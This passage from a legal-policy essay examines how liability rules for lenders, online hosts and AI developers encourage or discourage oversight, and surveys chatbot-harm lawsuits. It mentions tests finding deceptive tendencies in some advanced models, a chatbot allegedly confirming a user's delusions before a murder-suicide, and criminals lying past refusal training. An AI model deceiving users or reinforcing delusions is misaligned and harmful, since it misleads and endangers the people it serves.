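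Bellon found no change in production, which is evidence against the explanation that cheaper credit let these factories produce more. Smokestack emissions, which the Superfund law did not cover, did not change either. The increase in pollution was larger at firms that were heavily indebted or close to bankruptcy, where a lender would have had the most influence and the most reason to worry.

Bellon had no good data on the loans themselves and did not observe bankers' visits or telephone calls, so he inferred what lenders did from what happened to pollution. The inference also assumes that nothing else relevant changed in three states at the same time. Bellon checked 12 state-level economic and fiscal measures and found no such change. Even so, if the court's test had been stopping lenders from restraining polluters, abolishing it should have reduced pollution. It didn't, most likely because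 lenders could not escape the test by choosing not to inspect. An ordinary bank had some influence over its borrower whether or not it inspected, so it was closer to a firm that is liable either way. Its best options were to refuse the loan or to make sure the borrower did not pollute.

### Two online services and two libel suits

The law on online hosts penalised oversight more directly. CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter called Rumorville in its journalism forum. One outside company wrote the newsletter and another managed the forum. The developers of a rival publication sued CompuServe over statements about them in Rumorville. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a library or a news-stand and held that such a distributor is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe had no opportunity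 to read the newsletter before it appeared, and won. It had a contractual right to remove text that broke its standards, but the court held that this right did not make the forum's manager its agent.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It published rules on content, used software to screen out offensive words, and had "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued for $200 million. (Two of its leading figures later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

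In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and could be liable for a user's message even if it had never seen it. Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. The judge replied that its choice to exercise editorial control had "opened it up to a greater liability than CompuServe". Under this ruling and the earlier CompuServe ruling, a host faced the least risk of liability if it made no rules for users' messages and didn't read them.

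The judge considered whether his decision would lead other services to stop moderating. He thought this fear wrongly assumed that customers would not pay for a better-controlled service. Amazon kept its van cameras despite the legal risk, which lends his view some support. But a service that earns a few dollars a month from each subscriber can hardly charge enough to cover a $200 million claim over one message. Congress overturned the decision in February 1996, less than nine months later, before anyone could learn whether services would stop moderating.

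### The two protections in Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its publisher clause, no host or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Its removal clause protects a host that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

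A host that moderates needs protection from two kinds of plaintiff. Someone like Stratton Oakmont may sue over a message the moderators missed, and the publisher clause deals with those suits. A user may also sue because the moderators deleted a message the user thinks was harmless, which is the situation the removal clause was written for.

Congress could have protected hosts that miss a message more narrowly, by providing that moderation does not turn a distributor into a publisher. That rule would have resembled the trucking states' evidence exclusions, and hosts would still have been liable for libels they knew about. Instead, the publisher clause applies to every host and does not mention moderation, so a site that never reads its users' posts gets the same protection as Prodigy.

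A federal appeals court extended this logic in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company, but more advertisements appeared. The court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the advertisements. It reasoned that if knowledge made a host liable, any effort to investigate would produce more knowledge and therefore more liability, which would give hosts an incentive to stay ignorant.

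The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. A host also remains liable for content it helps create.

### Whether immunity removed the reason to moderate

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, set out the main objection in *Doe v. GTE* (2003). College athletes had sued the company that hosted websites selling videos secretly filmed in their changing rooms. Easterbrook observed that because precautions cost money, hosts with this immunity can be expected to skip them. He suggested that the publisher clause might be narrower, but did not need to decide because the athletes' claim failed for other reasons.

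Some hosts use the harmful material itself to attract an audience. The gossip site TheDirty invited anonymous submissions about private individuals, and its owner chose which to publish and added comments. A jury awarded $338,000 to Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader whom contributors had accused of sexual misconduct. An appeals court threw out the award in 2014 because the owner had not written or materially contributed to the defamatory posts. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes have proposed limiting the immunity to hosts that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services.

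Defenders of Section 230 reply that most hosts moderate anyway, because advertisers and users leave if they don't. The large social networks came to employ thousands of moderators while the law protected them from most lawsuits over users' posts. Defenders also argue that if hosts are liable for content they know about, they will delete anything that attracts a complaint, including lawful criticism. American copyright law gives this argument some support. Hosts generally have to remove material after a valid notice to keep their protection, and a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly a third of a large sample of these notices were of questionable validity.

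Recent events support both sides. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide, according to figures Australia's online safety regulator published in January 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop automatically scanning for less serious violations of its rules and wait for users to report them. The immunity was the same before and after these decisions, so it neither caused the earlier moderation nor preserved it. It let each company decide how much to moderate, based on its commercial and political judgement. That is reasonable for rude messages, but it works poorly when the victims are neither customers nor advertisers.

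### The European clause on voluntary investigations

European hosts had a similar worry. Under EU law, a host is generally exempt from liability for illegal content until it learns of the content, and must then remove it quickly. In 2011, the EU's highest court held in L'Oréal v eBay that a host could lose this exemption by playing an active role that gave it knowledge of, or control over, the content. Hosts could reasonably wonder whether searching for illegal content counted as an active role.

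Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a host does not lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. But it does lose the exemption if a moderator finds an illegal post and leaves it up, because the host then knows about the post. A host worried about liability might therefore still prefer not to look.

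The EU reduces that temptation in other ways. Anyone can send a host a notice, and a sufficiently precise notice can give the host knowledge without any investigation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce certain serious risks, and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Regulation gives these companies a reason to look, and the investigation clause only removes an obstacle to doing so.

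### A list of permitted acts or a general immunity

| What the firm does | Lender under the 1996 statute | Host under Section 230 | Host under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | Exempt | Immune | Exempt until it learns of illegal content |
| Finds a problem and does nothing | Exempt | Immune | Can be liable |
| Demands changes or cuts the customer off | Exempt | Immune | Exempt if it acts promptly |
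| Takes over the activity | Can be liable | Liable for content it helps create | Can be liable |

A list of protected acts is easier to rely on for the acts it names. A loan officer who sees inspections on the list can book one without waiting for a court to decide whether inspecting counts as managing. But drafters can list only the methods they know about. If a bank installed sensors that automatically closed a factory's valves, its lawyers would have to work out whether that was monitoring or control of environmental compliance. Section 230 doesn't list methods, so hosts have been able to introduce new kinds of automatic filter without asking whether each one made them publishers.

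The hosts' broader protection leaves victims worse off. Zeran could not hold America Online liable and did not know who had posted the advertisements. A lender's exemption also shifts costs to others when the borrower is bankrupt, but a lender that takes charge of the waste can still have to pay. That limit may discourage the most effective help. A bank with good engineers takes less legal risk by demanding that a failing factory deal with its drums of waste than by sending the engineers to manage the work.

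The lenders' list is closer to a general immunity than it looks, because the same statute also exempts a bank that never inspects. Buzbee pointed out that Congress did not require lenders to investigate the site to qualify for the exemption. Congress could have protected only lenders that commissioned an audit and followed up on the results, which would have made inspecting the cheaper choice for any bank worried about liability.

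## How US tort law treats AI developers that keep control of their models

In 1996 Congress listed the kinds of supervision that would not make lenders liable. AI developers have no such list, and American lawmakers have so far regulated little of what they do. Courts will therefore decide most questions about developers' liability under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Negligence is currently the only part of tort law that clearly applies to them. Many scholars want to replace or supplement it with strict liability, vicarious liability or the law on defective products. But Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that these alternatives could reward a developer for choosing the less safe option or make its liability depend on irrelevant technical details.

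This debate is mostly about what a self-interested company would have reason to do under each rule, and it offers little evidence of what AI companies have done.

### Evidence left by an API and by open weights

A victim normally has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, which may be easier when the developer keeps control of its model. If criminals use a model through an API to break into a hospital's computers, the developer may be able to tell from its logs which account asked for the code. If they instead download open weights and run them on their own machines, the hospital may never find out which model they used.

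Open-weight models are also harder to make safe, because the developer can't correct a flaw it discovers after release and people with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation can therefore favour the riskier kind of release.

In the following invented example, a developer is deciding how to release a model that could cause $10 million in harm.

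| | API access | Open weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that the victim can prove causation | 70% | 10% |
| Expected cost under strict liability | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance that a jury finds the developer careless | 10% | 80% |
| Expected cost under negligence | $7,000 | $24,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is $10 million multiplied by the chance of harm and the chance of proof. Compared with API access, releasing open weights triples the chance of harm but cuts the chance of proof to a seventh, so its expected cost is $40,000 lower. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the developer was careless. If juries are much more likely to find carelessness when a developer has given up control, API access becomes cheaper.

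Negligence gives the developer the right incentive in this example, but a weak one. API access prevents $200,000 of expected harm but saves the developer only $17,000 in expected liability. If reviewing customers' traffic costs $50,000, a developer that ignored its other reasons for keeping control would still publish the weights. If juries found open release careless less than about 23% of the time, open weights would be cheaper under negligence too.

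Courts might well be lenient with developers that release their models openly, because outside researchers can then study the models closely and companies can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Ramakrishnan expects that publishing even a model with dangerous hacking capabilities may often be reasonable once many similar models exist. But giving a model away does not guarantee immunity. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the assumption that it does to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that liability should not depend on openness. Even if courts agree with Choi, a hospital suing over a criminal attack would still have to prove which model the criminals used.

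Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. If similar reasoning raised the chance of proving causation for open weights from 10% to 40%, the developer's expected cost under negligence would rise from $24,000 to $96,000. Under strict liability, judges might quietly relax the causation requirement in the same way, or dismiss more claims for lack of proof. Ramakrishnan admits that the second possibility is speculative.

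A developer could also try to keep control of a model without keeping records. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court that took this view could hold the absence of logs against an API developer. This view would help the victims of an open model less, because the developer never controlled any logs on the criminals' computers.

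Ramakrishnan's release example is hypothetical, and Ramakrishnan names no developer that published weights to avoid leaving evidence. Closed access is the most common choice for the most advanced models. Companies have commercial reasons for either kind of release, since selling access brings in money and a free model can increase demand for something else the company sells. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some powerful models further by giving access first to selected users, including organisations that run critical infrastructure. A company trying to hide its model's role in cyberattacks would do the opposite. But current law applies negligence, which makes API access cheaper in the example, so this behaviour doesn't show what the companies would do under strict liability.

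When developers give trusted users early access, lawmakers can also consider liability and timing together. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which a longer period of restricted access can justify greater liability, since the liability has more time to encourage precautions while attackers are shut out. Where delaying wider access causes large losses, a shorter period with partial liability may be better. These results describe the best policy under the model's assumptions and don't predict which kind of release a developer will choose.

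### Treating the model like an employee

According to Ramakrishnan, the legal scholars Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis propose that courts treat an AI model rather like an employee. A court would ask whether the model's behaviour would have been negligent or otherwise wrongful if a person had done it. If so, the company or person behind the model would be vicariously liable.

If courts treated a sales chatbot's fraud as they would an employee's, a defrauded customer could sue the developer even where negligence law gives no claim. Even if the developer failed to test the chatbot properly, negligence law usually gives no claim for a purely financial loss unless the victim had a special relationship with the careless party. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), for example, a lender that had relied on an accounting firm's careless audit of another company could not recover its money for negligence.

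But vicarious liability depends on control. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) assumes that the party giving an AI agent its task has enough control to be vicariously liable. A developer that has published its model's weights generally does not have that much control. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who downloads an open model and asks it a question, and the model falsely calls an innocent person a convicted arsonist. The model is not acting for its developer, just as a young person who once received job training from a charity is not acting for that charity when they later injure someone at work.

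If courts adopted vicarious liability for AI, a developer that sells access to its model through an API could be liable both for its own negligence and for the model's behaviour, while a developer that published the same model would face only the negligence claim. This would give developers a new reason to give up control of their models, though selling access might still be worth more than the liability they would avoid.

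The rule could also distort the choice between safety measures at a developer that keeps control. Suppose the developer offers a model that can break into computer systems, and security companies use it to test their own defences. The developer could train the model to refuse anyone who seems malicious, or it could check each customer's identity, using software and staff, and give approved customers a version that answers readily. Suppose the identity checks would prevent more crime.

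If a developer relies on identity checks and a criminal gets past them, the model may help the criminal despite signs that would have alarmed a sensible person. A court could then find the model negligent and hold the developer vicariously liable. If the developer relies on refusal training instead, a criminal may still get help by telling a convincing lie. But a careful person might have believed the lie too, in which case the model would not be negligent and the developer would not be vicariously liable. Vicarious liability therefore gives the developer some reason to prefer refusal training, even though identity checks would work better.

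In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells one chatbot things that suggest they are suicidal, and the chatbot stores the conversation. A week later, the user asks a different chatbot from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The first chatbot would have been careless to answer, but the second had no warning. Vicarious liability would therefore expose the developer to less liability for the second chatbot's answer than for the same answer from the first, even though the developer had received the warning in both cases. A developer could reduce its exposure by not sharing warnings between its models.

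A court could try to solve this by treating all the chatbots on one website as a single agent. The developer would then face less liability if it split them between two websites, even if the same people used both.

These examples count most against replacing negligence with vicarious liability. If both applied, the user's family could argue that the developer itself was careless not to share the warning, and a victim of the criminal could argue that the developer should have checked identities. How much vicarious liability distorted the developer's choices would depend on how often those claims succeeded.

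Basing liability on how well the developer supervises would avoid some of these problems. Under American agency law, a party can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising someone who acts for it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy or supervise AI agents. A court would then ask whether the developer had supervised sensibly, so good identity checks would count in the developer's favour.

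### When a monitoring system is part of the product

Products liability lets people sue over injuries from defective products, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether AI models are products, although a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Even if other courts agree, products liability generally covers only products that somebody has sold or otherwise distributed.

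Suppose a developer runs a second AI model to monitor its chatbots for signs of a planned cyberattack, and the monitor misses one. If the monitor is built into a chatbot and can block its answers, a court may treat it as part of the product. The victim could then sue over a defect as well as for negligence. But the monitor might run on separate machines, read the output of all the developer's models and never send anything back to them. Ramakrishnan thinks calling that monitor part of a product would be hard to justify, which would leave the victim with only a negligence claim. The victim would also be limited to negligence if the developer relied on human reviewers, because an employee's failure to notice an alert is not a defect in the chatbot's design.

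Ramakrishnan's main objection is that such details should not decide a developer's liability. These details could also affect safety. A monitor that never sends anything back to the chatbot can alert staff, but it can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. A developer's lawyers might still prefer it because it is more legally separate from the product.

That preference would probably be weak. Under a common test for defective design, courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Many states also let victims claim negligence alongside a design defect. The difference between the two claims would matter more in California, where the maker has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

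When a jury hears both claims, the focus on design could also draw attention away from poor supervision. In a 1998 case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have designed the vehicle negligently if its design was not defective. A jury might likewise decide that the chatbot was well designed and give too little weight to the staff who ignored the monitoring system's alerts. The law professor Catherine Sharkey disagrees that products liability has this weakness. She argues that victims can use a developer's choices about testing and training data to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts that they can, but thinks the focus on design would sometimes distort how important those choices seem.

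Courts may not settle on a single rule. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that whether negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation applies should depend on how people use AI and what kind of harm results. A developer with thousands of customers might then have stronger legal reasons to monitor some of them than others.

### Tests that find a danger

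A developer's own safety tests, like the memo about the toymaker's logs, can become evidence for punitive damages. Even under strict liability, a jury could award more damages, including for pain and suffering, against a company that had known about the danger.

Makers of cars, chemicals and household products have the same reason to avoid finding out too much about their products, but regulators can order tests, reports or recalls. AI developers face fewer such requirements, although California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents.

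Testing carries the most legal risk for a developer that expects to find a problem it can't fix. The record of a test is good evidence of care if the developer repairs the flaw it found, but helps the victim if the developer releases the model anyway. Many safeguards for AI models remain imperfect even after much work, so developers may often release models with flaws they know about. Saying that nothing more was possible might not help them. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended the release of a dangerous model this way would invite punitive damages.

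A New York case suggests how knowledge of past behaviour could create a duty to act. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), the state's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who committed fraud. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to developers of models that might commit fraud, since tests have found deceptive tendencies in some advanced models. A developer that ran such tests would find it harder to argue that a later fraud was unforeseeable.

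A developer also risks liability if it does not monitor its systems. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radio receivers, which could have picked up forecasts of the storm. It did so even though most of the industry did not supply receivers. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI developer that ignores warning signs from its own systems is in an even weaker position than the tug company, because it already has the means of knowing about the danger. The comparison also helps a plaintiff suing a developer that collected no warnings, if collecting them would have been cheap and useful.

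Developers' statements in court suggest that they see some legal value in testing. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A developer with no record of testing could hardly make that argument. But these are lawyers' statements after an injury, so they don't show whether fear of lawsuits had made a company test less.

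Ramakrishnan concludes that any form of compensation for victims will tend to discourage developers from looking for evidence of harm, and proposes extra damages against developers that fail to investigate. But Ramakrishnan sees more promise in regulation, with officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly.

### Negligence, strict liability and the duty to monitor

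The main reply to the claim that liability discourages oversight is that a developer can also be negligent by failing to monitor. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should not be immune from a claim if its chatbot gives a suicidal user harmful information and readily available monitoring would have detected the user's distress. Several developers already use such safeguards, so one without them would have more trouble arguing that it followed normal practice.

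This reply works only if courts expect developers to monitor. A judge can end a negligence case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty to take the precaution. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. If judges treated AI developers the same way, a developer could sell API access without asking what the customer was building. By contrast, Florida's highest court ruled in 2008 that those who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Developers might therefore owe more supervision for a model that can help design a pathogen than for one that writes emails.

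Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many claims early, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful models off the market. The more claims they dismiss early, the less a developer gains under negligence law by monitoring its customers.

Strict liability would avoid arguments about duty and carelessness. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI development with blasting or keeping a pet tiger, to which strict liability already applies. Weil makes two further arguments against negligence, which Ramakrishnan disputes:

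- Some harms may come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so the victim can't identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, who thinks negligence can cover the release itself, cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.
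- Even if the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard with a system that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax this requirement, as they did in *Zuchowicz*.

Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to supervise its customers, because it would be liable whether or not it did. Even the release example supports strict liability if victims can prove causation equally well for open weights and API access. If they had a 70% chance of proving it in each case, the developer's expected cost would be $210,000 with open weights and $70,000 with API access. A legislature could therefore adopt Weil's rule and try to make causation easier to prove.

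Strict liability could still lead a developer to refuse customers, much as some lenders refused loans when they feared clean-up costs. Suppose a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay even when it had no reason to distrust the university, it might decline to supply the model. That would prevent this misdiagnosis but deprive others of a useful diagnostic tool.

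Strict liability also has less effect when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the less destructive release. Under negligence it has some reason, because a jury might find the safer choice reasonable and clear the developer of liability. This argument concerns catastrophes and has little bearing on cases such as a toymaker whose product injures one child.

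### Who checks the model's output

A deployer may check an AI system less carefully if it expects the developer to pay for the system's mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model of a professional, such as a doctor, who can use an AI system and pay to check its advice. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the professional can't see how much.

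Suppose the system recommends an operation that earns the doctor $1,000. After seeing the recommendation, the doctor believes there is a 10% chance that the operation will injure the patient, causing $20,000 of harm and costing the doctor $2,000 in lost reputation. If the doctor is liable, the expected cost of operating without checking is 10% of $22,000, or $2,200, which exceeds the fee by $1,200. The doctor should therefore check the advice or choose a safer treatment. If the developer is liable, the doctor's expected cost is only $200 in lost reputation, so the doctor can expect to gain $800 without checking.

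In the model, making the doctor liable produces the right amount of checking, but the developer spends nothing on improving accuracy because the doctor can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. Making the developer liable leads it to invest, though less than would be ideal. The doctor then usually checks too little, but may check too much in some cases where reputation matters a lot. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability for the doctor is worthwhile only if it leads to checking that is needed. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, making the developer liable may be better.

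They also consider making the doctor liable unless the doctor checked the advice, in which case the developer would pay. This would reward oversight directly, as Congress could have done by exempting only lenders that commissioned environmental audits. But a court would need reliable evidence that the doctor had checked.

Only the user can supervise the AI system in this model, so the model can't show whether liability would make an API developer monitor its customers more. The developer can't read the doctor's questions or cut off access, and its only safety decision is how much to spend on accuracy. The results also come from equations, without data on real doctors or developers. They do suggest that if developers were liable, a toymaker might test its talking bear less because it expected OpenAI to pay for any injury.

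Making only the toymaker liable has the opposite weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability is likely to do too little. The toymaker's ability to pay also matters. In a model by Hay and Spier (2005), which De Chiara and colleagues summarise, making users alone liable works well if they can pay for the harm they cause and everyone can see what the manufacturer spends on safety. If users can't pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the rest may help. A small toymaker could easily be unable to compensate a badly injured child, so a developer that had to cover the rest would have a financial reason to check on the toymaker before anyone got hurt.

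## Chatbot lawsuits that cite safety oversight against the overseer

By the start of September 2026, families and others had filed more than 30 American lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026). Plaintiffs filed another 30 on 2 September. Some plaintiffs cite a company's own safety work against it, such as a review before a model's release or a system that flagged a user's messages.

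No court is known to have issued a final judgment in any of the four disputes below. The companies have announced more safeguards since the suits began, but the announcements don't show how closely the companies now monitor their users or each other.

| Dispute | The oversight at issue | What the plaintiffs use it to show | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Microsoft's alleged approval of an OpenAI model | Microsoft shares the blame for releasing it | No known ruling on Microsoft |
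| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Google's research on its own earlier model | Google knew the danger | Most claims survived an early challenge, then the parties settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Automatic flags on a teenager's messages | OpenAI knew, and could have stepped in | No known judgment |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | A flag, a staff review and a ban | OpenAI knew, and should have told the police | No known judgment |

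### Microsoft's approval of GPT-4o

On 3 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had been telling ChatGPT for months that people were spying on him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, alleges that the chatbot confirmed his delusions and told him that her printer was a surveillance device, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). He was using GPT-4o, which also ran FoloToy's talking bear.

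In December 2025 the bank sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court. ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, so the claim against Microsoft concerns oversight of another company's system. The bank accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). The bank also says Microsoft profited from GPT-4o and is liable for harm caused by "the unsafe model it endorsed and helped bring to market" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

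The accusation presumably refers to the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly. OpenAI (2023) described the board in a statement for a British summit on AI safety. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability level, but the board did not decide which models to train. It strongly emphasized adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and it reviewed GPT-4 first. OpenAI wrote the statement before GPT-4o existed and warned that the board's role might change, so the statement can't show what Microsoft reviewed in 2024.

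If the allegation is true, Microsoft was in a similar position to the architects in Maroa, whose right to stop unsafe work became a duty to stop it. A company that wanted to avoid such a claim could refuse its approval until the testing was finished. But it could also give up its seat on the board, or ask for a short summary instead of the full test results, since the full results are more likely to show that the testing was rushed.

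Plaintiffs have reasons to sue Microsoft besides the approval, since it was OpenAI's largest investor and could afford to pay. They could also cite GPT-4o's system card (OpenAI's public safety report on the model), in which OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". A jury might therefore blame Microsoft for its part in the launch even if Microsoft had never had a vote. However, the law firm that brought the bank's suit had earlier sued OpenAI on behalf of the Raine family, and the *First Amended Complaint* in that case names unidentified investors as defendants but not Microsoft.

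The bank will probably have to prove that Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o. Courthouse News reports that at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the launch of some test versions of ChatGPT in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval. If the companies sometimes skipped approval, the existence of a review board does not prove that it reviewed GPT-4o. Records of a review would help Microsoft's defence if they showed it was thorough, and the bank if they showed it was hurried.

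No court appears to have ruled on the claim against Microsoft. The state courts have grouped the bank's suit with about a dozen others, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. These are probably the 12 suits that a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate in February 2026, pausing them until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By July, OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

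Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal suit over his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause it while the state case proceeded, because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. The judge was deciding which courts would hear the dispute and did not rule on liability.

Another plaintiff, Michele Lantieri, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026 over a psychotic episode in which she jumped from a moving vehicle. She alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. Her lawyers, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026), are also asking the court to order independent audits of OpenAI. If she wins, OpenAI could face more outside review, but it could also become riskier for a business partner to review OpenAI's safety.

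### Google and a chatbot it did not run

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14, after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which did not run the app. A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI or any part of it, according to Futurism.

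Garcia's case against Google goes back to 2021, when Google refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on there. The two wanted to release it, but Google cited its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the start-up's computing power in 2023, and in August 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's model and brought both founders back.

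In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims continue. The court accepted two ways in which Google might be liable. It did not find that Google had done anything wrong, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google and couldn't have run without Google's specialised chips. The court found these allegations sufficient. It added that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had already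 made public. That remark gives developers some reason to publish their work and stay away from whoever uses it. It doesn't settle whether a developer that releases open weights has supplied a component, since a customer can put the weights into a product unchanged.

The other was aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. This required Google to have actual knowledge, so carelessness or even recklessness in failing to find out would not be enough. The court illustrated the difference with cases about banks. In one, ignoring warning signs on a customer's account did not show that a bank knew of a fraud. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2014), the bank's investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which helped show that the bank knew about the customer's Ponzi scheme. Under this rule, a bank that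 investigates and then does nothing is therefore more exposed to liability than one that never investigates.

The court compared Google with the bank that had investigated. Internal reports had allegedly revealed LaMDA's defects, and several employees had studied the dangers to users. If that was true, the court said, Google could plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

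This was a generous reading of the evidence, since the research concerned Google's own model and Character.AI was a later product from another company. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the court could not yet consider what either company had done about the problem after 2021. Google might have shown later that it thought the danger had been dealt with. The court also did not describe Google auditing or monitoring the app. The case therefore shows how a company's research can become evidence of what it knew, and is only indirectly about supervising a customer. If Google had audited Character.AI, found the same defects and kept supplying the chips, the audit would have been much stronger evidence for Garcia.

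The kind of help also mattered, because routine business services don't count as substantial assistance. In 2023 the US Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter responsible for terrorists who used the site like everyone else, whereas Google allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that sends engineers to work on a customer's product therefore looks more exposed to liability than one that sells identical API access to thousands of organisations, although a court should hesitate to treat the engineers' work as wrongful assistance if they came to install safety filters.

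The same ruling, the Florida decision mentioned earlier that treated a chatbot as a product, also allowed claims over a lack of oversight. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages and had no way to report problems, and the court allowed product liability claims based on such design choices. Character Technologies could therefore be liable for supervising its users too little, while Google's earlier caution about LaMDA helped Garcia's case against Google.

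The case ended before a jury could consider this. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Flagged messages in the Raine case

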